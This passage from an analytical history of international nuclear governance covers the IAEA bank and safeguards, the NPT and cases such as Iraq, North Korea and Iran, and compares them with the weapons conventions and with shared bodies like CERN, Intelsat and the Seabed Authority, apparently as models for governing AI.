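On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly a much smaller version of the idea that had failed in 1946. By then the United States had set off 42 nuclear test explosions, and the Soviet Union had tested a device that used fusion. Eisenhower expected the knowledge to reach other countries eventually, "possibly all others" (*Atoms for Peace*, Eisenhower Library, 1953). He wanted the governments with nuclear programmes to start giving some of their uranium and fissile material to a new International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency would guard this "bank of fissionable material" and allocate it for electricity, medicine and farming.

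Eisenhower's proposed bank could open with a few kilograms of uranium, whereas Lilienthal's Atomic Development Authority would have needed control of the world's supply before it was much use. Nobody would have to search anyone else's territory, because the agency could weigh what arrived. Eisenhower recommended the plan partly because it could begin without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" that went with any attempt at worldwide inspection. Going first was also less dangerous, since a government whose rival stopped contributing would have lost only one small deposit.

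Eisenhower hoped the deposits would also begin to shrink the stockpiles, but this depended on the amounts, which he left to private talks. If one country had 1,000 kg of bomb material and its rival had 200 kg, a deposit of 100 kg each would take a tenth of the first country's stock and half of the second's. Either could also make more material to replace its deposit, and without inspection the other would not know.

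### An agency with an empty bank

The agency's founding treaty, the *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1956), took effect on 29 July 1957. Some of its provisions resemble the 1946 plan. The agency may acquire its own plants, and it must spread its stores of fissile material so that no country or region holds a large concentration. The consultants of 1946 had wanted a "strategic balance" for the same reason. But members need contribute only what "they deem advisable", and inspectors may examine only projects that the agency has helped or activities that governments ask the agency to check.

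The statute also lets the agency require a country that receives its help to deposit any plutonium beyond what it needs for research and for its reactors, "in order to prevent stockpiling". The agency has never used this power. It would have to return the material promptly when the country asked for it for a peaceful use. The agency would have custody of the plutonium but not own it. Other governments would still get some warning, because a country that wanted the plutonium for bombs would first have to ask for it back or seize it. Experts from member countries discussed an international plutonium store from 1978 to 1982 but could not agree on one. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, owned about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2024, most of it stored in Britain and France.

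The bank stayed almost empty because suppliers preferred to deal with their customers directly. In a speech reproduced by ICAAD, an American delegate told governments still settling the statute that his country had negotiated atomic agreements with 39 nations. He offered this as a sign of American commitment to the new agency. But a country that could get uranium from Washington had little reason to apply to the agency, and Washington gained more influence over countries it supplied directly. The Soviet Union also supplied its allies directly. In 1959 the agency arranged its first supply of material, three tonnes of Canadian uranium for a Japanese research reactor, and few large orders followed.

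The International Atomic Energy Agency came to inspect far more nuclear material than it ever owned. Supplier countries did not want the expense and awkwardness of checking on their own customers indefinitely, and during the 1960s they began to transfer the job to the agency.

### The bargain of 1968

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), opened for signature in July 1968 and in force since March 1970, made inspection a general duty. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons, but must not help others get them and must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the agency check all their nuclear material. In return, every member has a right to peaceful nuclear energy and to related trade.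 Any member may leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

Japan and the European Community members without nuclear weapons objected in 1967 that only countries like theirs would have to accept inspectors, as the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy* (1977) records. They worried that inspections would slow down their nuclear industries and expose commercial secrets while their American competitors went uninspected. President Lyndon Johnson responded by offering to open American civil plants to inspection, and an agreement to do so took effect in 1980. The offer eased the commercial concern, but American military plants stayed closed to inspectors, so it did not reduce the larger inequality between countries with nuclear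 weapons and those without.

Almost every country has joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and all three built bombs.

The treaty adopts the system that Lilienthal's board had rejected, in which governments own the dangerous plants and inspectors watch them. A country may legally enrich uranium and separate plutonium if it declares the work. The treaty added near-universal membership and a standing body of inspectors to the inspection schemes of the 1940s, and people usually have this combination in mind when they propose an "IAEA for AI".

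### How safeguards work

The agency calls its checks safeguards. In a country under full safeguards they run in six steps:

1. Declaration. The government lists its nuclear plants, supplies their designs, and reports how much uranium, plutonium and thorium each one holds.
2. Material accounting. Each plant keeps books on nuclear material much as a shop keeps books on stock, and the government sends regular reports to the agency.
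3. Seals and cameras. Inspectors put tamper-evident seals on containers and cameras in storage halls, so that they need not recount everything on each visit.
4. Inspection. They visit to compare the books with what is there, take samples and check the seals.
5. Report to the Board. If something is wrong and the government does not explain it, the director general tells the Board of Governors, on which 35 member countries sit. The Board decides by majority vote whether the country has broken its agreement.
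6. Referral. The Board reports a violation to the UN Security Council.

At most, the IAEA can withdraw its own assistance from an offending country, call for the return of materials supplied and suspend the country's membership rights. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the agency's role as supplying information to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force.

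Rafael Grossi, the director general, told the Council in October 2026 that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field in the previous year and carried out checks at more than 1,400 plants and other locations, according to Shorouk News' *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية*. They averaged about ten days at each place. Lilienthal's board had cited an estimate that a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. At that rate, 14,000 days of inspection would cover one plant for about seven weeks. Accounting, seals and cameras allow the agency to inspect with far fewer people than was expected in 1946.

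### Eighty kilograms in doubt

Accounting works less well as plants get bigger. For each plant, inspectors add up

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The difference between the amount of plutonium in a plant's records and the amount measured there is rarely zero, even when nobody has taken any, because plutonium sticks to the insides of pipes and every instrument is slightly inaccurate.

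Japan designed its long-delayed reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to extract about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel. If the measurements at a plant of this size have a combined uncertainty of 1 per cent, about 80 kg is in doubt each year. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg as enough for one bomb, so the amount in doubt would be enough for ten.

Thefts are harder to detect than one would expect from the ratio. If the error has a standard deviation, or typical size, of 80 kg, inspectors would have to ignore any apparent loss below about 132 kg to keep false alarms to 5 per cent. If someone then took 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would rise only from 5 per cent to about 6. It would reach 90 per cent only if the thief took about 234 kg, enough for 29 bombs.

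Inspectors can detect smaller losses by balancing the plant's material accounts more often. The plant handles about 667 kg in a month, so the measurement uncertainty falls to 6.7 kg, and an alarm with the same 5 per cent false-alarm rate would catch a sudden loss of 8 kg about a third of the time. But twelve such tests a year bring a nearly even chance of at least one false alarm, and a thief could still take a little every month. If a scale always reads slightly too high, the monthly errors add up instead of cancelling out.

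The agency therefore supplements accounting with other safeguards at such plants. Its staff check during construction that the pipes run where the drawings show them, measure samples in their own laboratory on the site, and use cameras and radiation detectors to watch the few places where plutonium could leave. Together, these measures make it much harder to steal the 80 kg, though nobody can reliably estimate the chance of fooling a camera, as one can for an error in weighing.

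Lilienthal's board had imagined almost the same case of missing plutonium in 1946. Under international ownership, the Authority's own accountants would have had the same 80 kg in doubt, but no government with a motive to exploit the error would have controlled the plant, so long as the staff were loyal to the Authority. The board also warned that governments could build up bomb material legally and then quickly break the agreement. Better cameras do not prevent this, since everyone may know where the plutonium is until the day the government expels the inspectors.

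### Iraq, South Africa and North Korea

Iraq was a member of the treaty, and inspectors visited its declared reactors about twice a year during the 1980s without finding anything seriously wrong. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha, a site that the agency had been visiting for years. Iraqi engineers had revived an electromagnetic method that the Americans had used at Oak Ridge during the Second World War and then abandoned. Inspectors had found no sign of the programme in the declared plants' records because it used uranium that was not listed in them.

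In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, which each country can choose to add to its existing safeguards agreement. A country that accepts it must report on its uranium mines, nuclear research and manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, the spinning machines that most enrichment plants use. Inspectors can visit places outside the declared plants, usually at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to test for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. More than 140 countries have accepted it. The protocol brings safeguards closer to the 1946 plan in one respect, because inspectors now look for early signs of a secret programme, such as a mine or a workshop, and a programme needs several of these at once. But the countries that cause most concern can decline the protocol, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

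South Africa built six bombs in the 1970s and 1980s, dismantled them, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme only in 1993, and then invited the International Atomic Energy Agency to look anywhere it wished. Inspectors went through years of the enrichment plant's operating records to check that the amount of uranium left was about what the plant could have made. They found no sign that the government had kept any back. Inspectors had not persuaded South Africa to disarm, but their work gave its neighbours a reason to believe that it had. It is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and given them all up.

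In North Korea, inspectors detected cheating, but this did not stop the country from building a bomb. The government told them in 1992 that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. Chemical analysis showed that it had done so several times, so it probably had more. When the agency demanded to see two waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the treaty. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze its reactor under the agency's watch for eight years. The agreement collapsed at the end of 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. China, its neighbour and main supporter, has a veto in the Security Council, which imposed sanctions after the test.

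### Iran

Iran ran a secret weapons project, the Amad Plan, around the turn of the century. An exiled opposition group exposed its hidden nuclear work in 2002, and inspectors later confirmed much of it, as Wasil and colleagues recount. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, with Russia and China voting in favour, and the Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, then imposed sanctions. In a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran accepted close monitoring and agreed not to enrich beyond 3.67 per cent uranium-235, enough for a power station. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran gradually abandoned the limits and was enriching to 60 per cent by 2021.

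Inspectors were at the main plants almost every day and knew that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. A bomb normally takes about 90 per cent. The NPT sets no limit on enrichment, so the level did not in itself breach the treaty. Lilienthal's board had feared this kind of legal stockpile. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) puts it at enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 as enough for one weapon, and 440.9 kg at 60 per cent contains about 265 kg.

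On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear plants the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety, according to its own account, published in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister agreed in Cairo that September on how inspections could resume. But Iran took no steps to carry out the deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, and formally ended it on 20 November, when the Board passed another resolution against Iran. A second war with Israel and the United States began in February 2026.

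The Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council three times, as ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) points out. It voted to do so on 9 September 2026, fifteen months after its finding of non-compliance, by 23 votes to 3, with Russia and China against. The Security Council needs nine votes and no veto to act. That rule was the same in 2006, when both countries supported referring Iran, so the change is in relations between the great powers. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the new referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

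According to a report that Grossi circulated on 13 November 2026, inspectors no longer know the location or condition of the 440.9 kg, or of a further 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, 2026). That autumn they had been inside only the Bushehr power station (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, 2026). They have never inspected a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran told them about shortly before the first war. Grossi concluded that he could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, though this is not evidence that it has. Five days later he again asked for "gradual, technical steps" (JNS, *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material*, 2026).

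In a note printed in Mehr News Agency's *ايران* (2026), Iran's diplomats in Vienna argue that the country's safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime. Grossi replies that no country can suspend such an agreement on its own. The ambassador, Reza Najafi, has also said that safe access to the bombed plants is "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The government also complains of spying, accusing the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover for attacks, and it protested when Washington offered a $20 million reward for information on Iran's nuclear work.

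This complaint fits Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security well. According to The Business Times, military action has followed the agency's findings twice in eighteen months, and an inspector who found the missing uranium would also have identified a target for attack. But a government secretly making a bomb would make the same complaint, and outsiders cannot tell the two cases apart without inspectors.

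Israel and the United States attacked Iran without waiting for the Security Council. Henry Wallace had said in 1946 that other powers could do this. But the attacks ended the near-daily inspections that had shown how much uranium Iran had, and nobody outside the country now knows how much of it survives. The International Atomic Energy Agency believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site.

### Germs without inspectors, chemicals with them

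The treaties on biological and chemical weapons offer a rough comparison of a ban that relies on trust with one that has inspectors.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids countries to develop, make or store germs and toxins as weapons, but it has no inspectors. Members consult each other about suspicions, exchange information voluntarily, and can complain to the Security Council. In this it resembles the French clause of 1932 against germ bombs. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that looked after the treaty documents, expanded its biological weapons programme after signing, and the programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and other governments were suspicious but could not check. Defectors eventually exposed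 the programme, as Wasil and colleagues note.

From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated an inspection system. The United States rejected it, partly because visits might reveal the commercial secrets of its drug and biotechnology companies. American officials also argued that visits would not catch a determined cheat, since a laboratory can grow a large quantity of bacteria from one small tube and destroy it within hours. This argument has some merit, but Iraq provides some evidence against it. United Nations inspectors there asked why the country had imported tonnes of growth medium that its hospitals could not have used, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. However, those inspectors had powers that no government would accept unless it had just lost a war.

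The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Its founders modelled its permanent body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, on the IAEA. Governments must declare their chemical weapons and the factories that made them, and destroy both while inspectors watch. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants. In July 2023, the United States destroyed the last of the more than 72,000 tonnes that members had declared. No comparable evidence exists for biological weapons, because no organisation was responsible for collecting it.

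The OPCW has been much less successful with stocks that governments hide. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb it. It gave up some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but kept part of its programme undeclared and used chemical weapons again, as inspectors established in several cases. Russia shielded Syria in the Security Council, and the other members of the convention could do little more than suspend Syria's voting rights, which they did in 2021. Any member may demand a surprise "challenge inspection" of another, but none has done so in almost thirty years. Governments may fear that a search will find nothing and embarrass them, or that they will be inspected next.

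Comparing the two records does not show how much difference inspectors made, because chemical weapons are also easier to count than biological ones. Armies need them by the tonne, and the factories that make them use distinctive equipment. Still, inspectors in Syria gave other governments proof within a few years, while the Soviet biological programme ran for about two decades after the ban and no one outside could prove it.

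### Attempts to share ownership again

In 1957, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg founded Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, and made it the legal owner of all civil fissile material on their territory. Euratom has its own inspectors and a supply agency with first claim on such material. This resembles the international ownership that Lilienthal's board proposed, but Euratom's ownership is largely nominal. Whoever lawfully holds the material may use it without limit, and the founding treaty exempts military material, so France could build its bomb, which it first tested in 1960. When the members without nuclear weapons joined the NPT, the IAEA signed an agreement with them and Euratom. According to the text on Law Insider, one aim of the agreement is to avoid "unnecessary duplication" of inspections.

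Some European governments have also owned enrichment plants jointly. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges through a joint company, Urenco. Each partner could see what the others were doing, which mattered a good deal because one of them was West Germany. But A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home in the mid-1970s. He used them for Pakistan's bomb and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The consultants of 1946 had accepted that a shared enterprise would spread knowledge. Urenco has since supplied plants in France and the United States with sealed machines whose workings the host country cannot see.

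In the 1970s Iran's government under the shah lent more than $1 billion to Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, and acquired a 10 per cent interest in it. After the revolution of 1979 the two sides disputed the loan and future deliveries, and Iran never received any enriched uranium from Eurodif. Iranian officials have cited this ever since as a reason not to depend on a plant in another country.

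In 2005 a group of experts under Bruno Pellaud, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, reported on how governments might share enrichment and reprocessing. Its five options ran from the mildest to the most demanding:

- better long-term contracts in the existing market
- guarantees of supply with the IAEA behind them
- voluntary conversion of national plants to shared ones
- new regional plants under joint ownership
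- a worldwide system of shared plants, with the IAEA taking part

Governments have made most progress on the guarantees. Countries that already enriched uranium did not want to give up their plants, and many others suspected that sharing was a way of asking them to renounce a right they had under the NPT. Customers could also buy fuel easily on the open market, so few saw a need for new arrangements.

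In 2019 the IAEA took delivery of uranium for a bank in Kazakhstan like the one Eisenhower had described. The agency owns up to 90 tonnes of it, enough to fill one large power reactor, and keeps it at a metallurgical plant in the city of Oskemen. A country can buy from this reserve if its normal supplier cuts it off for political reasons and its safeguards record is clean. The agency bought the uranium with about $150 million from donors, including $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett. None of this uranium came from weapons, and the largest transfer of weapons uranium to civilian use took place without a bank. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel.

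The reserve in Kazakhstan has probably not changed any government's mind about enrichment. A country with a good record can nearly always find a seller, and one like Iran, which has the strongest reasons to fear being cut off, would not qualify to buy from the reserve.

Negotiators turned to joint ownership again in the spring of 2025, when the United States and Iran held talks through Oman. They discussed a consortium in which Iran would enrich uranium for power stations with neighbours such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Iran could say it was still enriching, and its neighbours would have their own engineers inside the plant. The two sides disagreed about where to put the plant. Washington wanted enrichment on Iranian soil to end, while Tehran would accept a consortium only in addition to its own programme.

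Each answer has a weakness that the planners of 1946 knew about. If the plant is in Iran, the government can expel the foreigners and keep the machines. Lilienthal's board relied on similar plants in other countries to balance a seizure, but a region with a single plant has no such balance. If the plant is abroad, Iran has to trust its partners to deliver, which it says it did with Eurodif. Israel attacked before the negotiators settled the question, and by November 2026 there were still no serious negotiations on limiting Iran's programme. A consortium would also be no safeguard against the 440.9 kg that Iran has already enriched, which inspectors would have to find first.

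## Shared ownership of laboratories, satellites and the seabed

Governments have shared ownership more fully in fields other than nuclear energy. The best-known examples are CERN, a physics laboratory near Geneva; Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites; and the International Seabed Authority, which controls mining on the deep ocean floor. People who want states to build advanced AI together often cite CERN and Intelsat as models. The three bodies had very different rules about who paid, who voted, who benefited, and who could leave and compete.

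### A laboratory without secrets

CERN grew partly out of the atomic talks of 1946. Kowarski (1961) recalls in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* that the UN Atomic Energy Commission brought physicists together with diplomats, and the physicists soon realised they could use what they learned there for their own projects. They needed particle accelerators, machines that drive particles to very high energies for experiments, and no European government would pay alone for one that could match the Americans'. Politicians, meanwhile, were looking for joint projects that would make European unity visible.

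Nuclear research attracted public money, but it also "invited security-mindedness and separatism", in Kowarski's words. The founders therefore chose high-energy physics, the study of the particles that make up matter. It was close enough to uranium fission to benefit from its prestige, but not so close that it broke any country's secrecy rules. Britain and France could join without opening their own atomic programmes.

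CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires the organisation to have "no concern with work for military requirements" and to make its results generally available. Members may withhold any information whose disclosure they think would harm their security. The trade-off between transparency and security hardly arises in such a laboratory, because visitors can learn nothing there that would help them attack the host.

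CERN's members pay according to national income, but each has one vote. In the first scale of contributions, which Kowarski reprints, Britain and France each paid 23.84 per cent, West Germany 17.70, Italy 10.20 and Greece 0.97. The council needs a two-thirds majority to pass a budget. With twelve members, the eight smallest contributors, who together paid 24.42 per cent, could in principle have passed a budget against the wishes of the four largest.

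The convention gave the large countries some protection. It could take effect only when seven states that would together pay at least 75 per cent of the costs had ratified it. By July 1954 seven states had ratified, but their shares came to only 44.54 per cent, so CERN had to wait for France and West Germany, which both ratified on 29 September. The convention also let the council cap any member's share of the costs and let members leave after seven years. Yugoslavia left at the end of 1961. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983.

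Members could also compete with CERN, and West Germany and Britain both built their own accelerators. The United States never joined, but American physicists at Brookhaven, near New York, gave CERN's designers their new method of focusing a beam and then built a machine similar to CERN's. Kowarski calls this a "friendly race", and its outcome put nobody in danger. CERN finished first, in November 1959.

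Kowarski credits CERN's success to a clear and ambitious goal, building the biggest machine in the world, and to scientists who helped plan it from the start. He also thinks it helped that the project could start cheaply. In 1952 eleven governments signed an agreement for a provisional body that planners expected to cost no more than $250,000. By the time the permanent organisation legally existed, it had 120 staff and builders had been digging on the site for four months. The Atomic Development Authority of 1946 could not have started on such a small scale. Kowarski was one of CERN's first directors, so he may be generous to his colleagues. His reasons also explain the quick start better than they explain why governments agreed.

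Because CERN publishes its work, countries that pay nothing get much of the scientific benefit. Members also get places for their researchers and contracts for their firms. In 1993 CERN gave away the software for the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee had invented there, and non-members gained as much from it as members did. Despite this openness, CERN ended its co-operation with Russia in November 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine.

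### How Intelsat turned money into votes

The United States was far ahead in satellites when it invited other countries to share them. In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company, to set up a worldwide system with foreign partners. Intelsat began in August 1964 with eleven countries, according to Comsat's own history, COMSAT (1978).

The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) contains the founding terms. Each member had a quota that set its share of the cost, ownership and votes. Negotiators based the quotas largely on forecasts of telephone traffic. Comsat, which represented the United States, had 61.0 per cent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. Of the planned $200 million cost, the American share was $122 million and Austria's, at 0.2 per cent, was $400,000.

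The governing committee made ordinary decisions by a majority of votes cast. Major decisions, such as the choice of satellite, budgets, charges and large contracts, needed 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, a total of 73.5 at the start. If members could not agree within sixty days on certain questions about the first global system, including its budget and launches, the required margin fell to 8.5 votes.

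| Members in favour | Votes | Ordinary decision | Major decision (73.5) | After sixty days (69.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 61.0 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| United States, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| United States, Britain and France | 75.5 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone except the United States | 39.0 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

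The Europeans held 30.5 votes and could block a major decision if they all voted together. But after sixty days the Americans needed only 8.5 votes from other members to outvote them, exactly the number that Canada, Australia and Japan held. A European boycott of the first system's budget would therefore have achieved little.

Each new member reduced the existing members' quotas in proportion, but the agreement limited newcomers' original quotas to 17 per cent in total. If newcomers had taken all of that, the United States would still have had 61 × 0.83, or 50.6 votes. A poor country that joined could use the satellites at the same rate as everyone else, but it had almost no chance of changing a decision.

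Comsat, an American company, was the system's main owner and also managed it on the committee's behalf. Under the agreement, Comsat was to spread contracts among the members in proportion to their quotas when bids were equally good. American firms were so far ahead that they won most of the work anyway.

Other governments put up with this partly because the terms were temporary. They could leave on three months' notice if they paid their share of contracts already signed, but they had few alternatives. The Soviet Union stayed out and founded a smaller rival, Intersputnik, with its allies in 1971.

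Intelsat's members had to let one another use inventions made under Intelsat contracts, but the agreement excluded launcher technology. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead a long way, so the exclusion kept the most dangerous technology under national control. It also gave the United States power over competitors. France and West Germany built their own satellite, Symphonie, but had no working rocket to launch it. The United States agreed to launch it only if the two countries did not use it to compete commercially with Intelsat. That condition helped persuade European governments to develop the Ariane rocket.

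### The new terms of 1971

The INTELSAT Plenipotentiary Conference met in Washington in February 1969 to replace the temporary terms. Its *Statements of Committee I of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) lists membership, the main organs and voting among the subjects for negotiation. Governments agreed on a new treaty in August 1971, and it came into force on 12 February 1973, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981).

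Under the new terms, Intelsat adjusted shares each year according to how much each member used the satellites, and no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes on the board. A proposal needed the support of either at least four governors who held two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, however few votes they held. With 40 per cent, the United States could block a two-thirds majority by itself, but if only two other governors joined it in opposing a proposal, the rest of the board could still pass it. Governments also gained an assembly with one vote each, and by 1979 an international staff had replaced Comsat as manager.

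The United States gave up control of the organisation while it was still the largest user. In return it kept nearly the whole non-communist world in a system that American companies mostly built. Its share fell to about a quarter in the 1980s as other countries' traffic grew.

Members who wanted a separate international system had to consult Intelsat about the economic harm, but the assembly could only make recommendations. The United States, the largest member, used this freedom in 1984, when President Ronald Reagan decided that private American competitors were in the national interest. The first of them, PanAmSat, launched a satellite in 1988. At about the same time, fibre-optic cables took telephone traffic away from Intelsat. In 2000 Congress threatened to restrict Intelsat's access to the American market unless it became a private company. Intelsat, which then had nearly 150 member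 countries, did so in July 2001. SES, a Luxembourg satellite company, bought it in 2025.

Joint ownership worked for 37 years and ended because ordinary companies had become able to provide the service. A small intergovernmental body still checks that poor and remote countries have connections.

### The common heritage of mankind

On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, spoke to a General Assembly committee about the deep seabed. Parts of the seabed hold polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps containing manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. Pardo warned that the few countries with the technology would soon divide the ocean floor among themselves and put weapons on it. He proposed an international agency that would act as trustee for everyone, and he expected it to earn about $5 billion a year by 1975, mainly for poor countries.

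In 1970 the General Assembly declared the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind. Under this principle, no state or company may claim the area, an international body manages it for everyone, all countries share the benefits, and nobody uses it for war. The principle goes further than the older freedom of the high seas, which lets anyone catch fish in the open ocean and keep them.

Governments negotiated a full law of the sea from 1973 to 1982. Most developing countries wanted the new International Seabed Authority to do all the seabed mining itself, through a company called the Enterprise. The United States and other industrial countries wanted an office that would do little more than issue licences. In 1974 mining seemed closer than it was, partly because the *Glomar Explorer* was at sea, a ship supposedly built to collect nodules for Howard Hughes. The CIA had invented the mining story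 to hide an attempt to raise a sunken Soviet submarine.

The Law of the Sea Convention of 1982 compromised between the two camps by letting private or state companies mine under contract alongside the Enterprise. It also gave coastal states the minerals within 200 nautical miles of their shores, including nearly all the known offshore oil and gas, and left for shared ownership the part of the seabed that nobody could yet exploit.

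### One applicant, two mines

The Enterprise needed somewhere to mine, and surveying the deep ocean is expensive. The convention solved this with a version of the rule that children use to share a cake, in which one cuts and the other chooses:

1. A company surveys an area large enough for two mines.
2. It divides the area into two parts that it considers equal in value, and gives the Authority its data on both.
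3. The Authority chooses one part and reserves it for the Enterprise or for developing countries.
4. The company can get a contract for the other part.

Suppose the area is worth $8 billion. If the company divides it into two parts of equal value, it keeps $4 billion whichever part the Authority chooses. If it offers parts worth $5 billion and $3 billion and calls them equal, the Authority can study the data, take the better part and leave the company with $3 billion. An honest company therefore does best to make the two parts equal in value.

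But if the Authority cannot judge the data and chooses at random, the company gets $4 billion on average however it divides the area, so it has no particular reason to divide it fairly. If the company can make the poorer part look richer, the Authority will choose that part and the company will keep the other, worth $5 billion. The rule works only if the Authority has good geologists or the company is honest. Even when it fails, the Authority gets a surveyed site for free.

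Developing countries argued that a mine site was useless without the technology to mine it, since only a few firms in rich countries knew how to lift nodules from a depth of several kilometres. The convention therefore obliged contractors to sell their technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy equivalent technology on the open market. Developing countries that worked a reserved site could ask for the same. The companies replied that they would be equipping a competitor that paid them less than the knowledge was worth. Both complaints were reasonable, and the two sides would have found it hard to agree on a price for machines that nobody had yet used commercially.

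Member states also had to finance the Enterprise's first mine, half through interest-free loans and half by guaranteeing its debts. The United States then paid a quarter of the UN's budget, so if the mine had cost $1 billion, it would have lent $125 million and guaranteed another $125 million. Reagan refused to sign the treaty because he objected to the compulsory sale of technology, limits on production, and the possibility that other countries could later amend the treaty without American consent.

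### What changed in 1994

By 1990 metal prices had fallen, several mining consortia had given up, and most industrial countries had still not joined the convention. The end of the Cold War had also weakened the case for planned economies, and the Enterprise partly depended on that case. In July 1994 governments signed another agreement that kept the Authority and replaced most of what the Americans disliked.

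| Subject | Convention of 1982 | Agreement of 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Contractors must sell it to the Enterprise if it cannot buy it elsewhere | The Enterprise buys on the open market or gets it through joint ventures |
| Money for the Enterprise | Members lend or guarantee the cost of its first mine | Members have no duty to pay |
| The Enterprise's first mines | It may work alone | It must begin with joint ventures |
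| Production | A ceiling protects mines on land | No ceiling, but limits on subsidies |
| Votes in the Council | Two-thirds, three-quarters or consensus, depending on the subject | If there is no consensus, two-thirds, unless most members of any one of four groups object |
| Later amendments | A review conference could eventually bind every member | No such power |

Three of the four groups in the Council have only four members each, so three countries in any one of them can block a decision. One group must include the country that had the world's largest economy when the convention took effect, if that country joins. Negotiators wrote that provision for the United States, which has never taken the seat because the Senate has not approved the convention.

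Companies must still offer two sites, but the company that surveyed a reserved site now has the first right to mine it in partnership with the Enterprise. If the Enterprise does not apply for the site within a set period of at least fifteen years, the company may apply instead. The Enterprise has never mined anything, so these rights may become more valuable than the developing countries' original claim.

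Some developing countries have used reserved sites without waiting for it. Nauru and Tonga sponsor two subsidiaries of the Canadian firm The Metals Company to explore areas that earlier applicants had to set aside. The two countries receive fees and may later receive royalties, while the company owns the technology and would keep most of any profit. The drafters in 1982 had hoped developing countries would do the mining themselves.

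### Mining without the Authority

In 2026 the Authority had 172 members and still no rules for commercial mining. Governments ended that summer's annual meeting without agreeing on any, as dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026) reported. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), the Authority had issued 31 exploration contracts. More than 45 states wanted to postpone mining until scientists understand the damage it would do. Inside Climate News' *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre* (2026) noted in November that nobody had begun commercial mining anywhere, so after more than thirty years there was no income to share.

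In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters. The United States has had its own seabed mining law since 1980. Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) explains that under this law the American government treats mining as a freedom of the high seas that it may license for its own citizens. It argues that, as a non-member, it is not bound by the Authority's rules. Opponents reply that the common heritage principle has become general international law, which binds everyone. Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026) describes how the government has long treated the convention as a statement of customary law, which complicates the American position.

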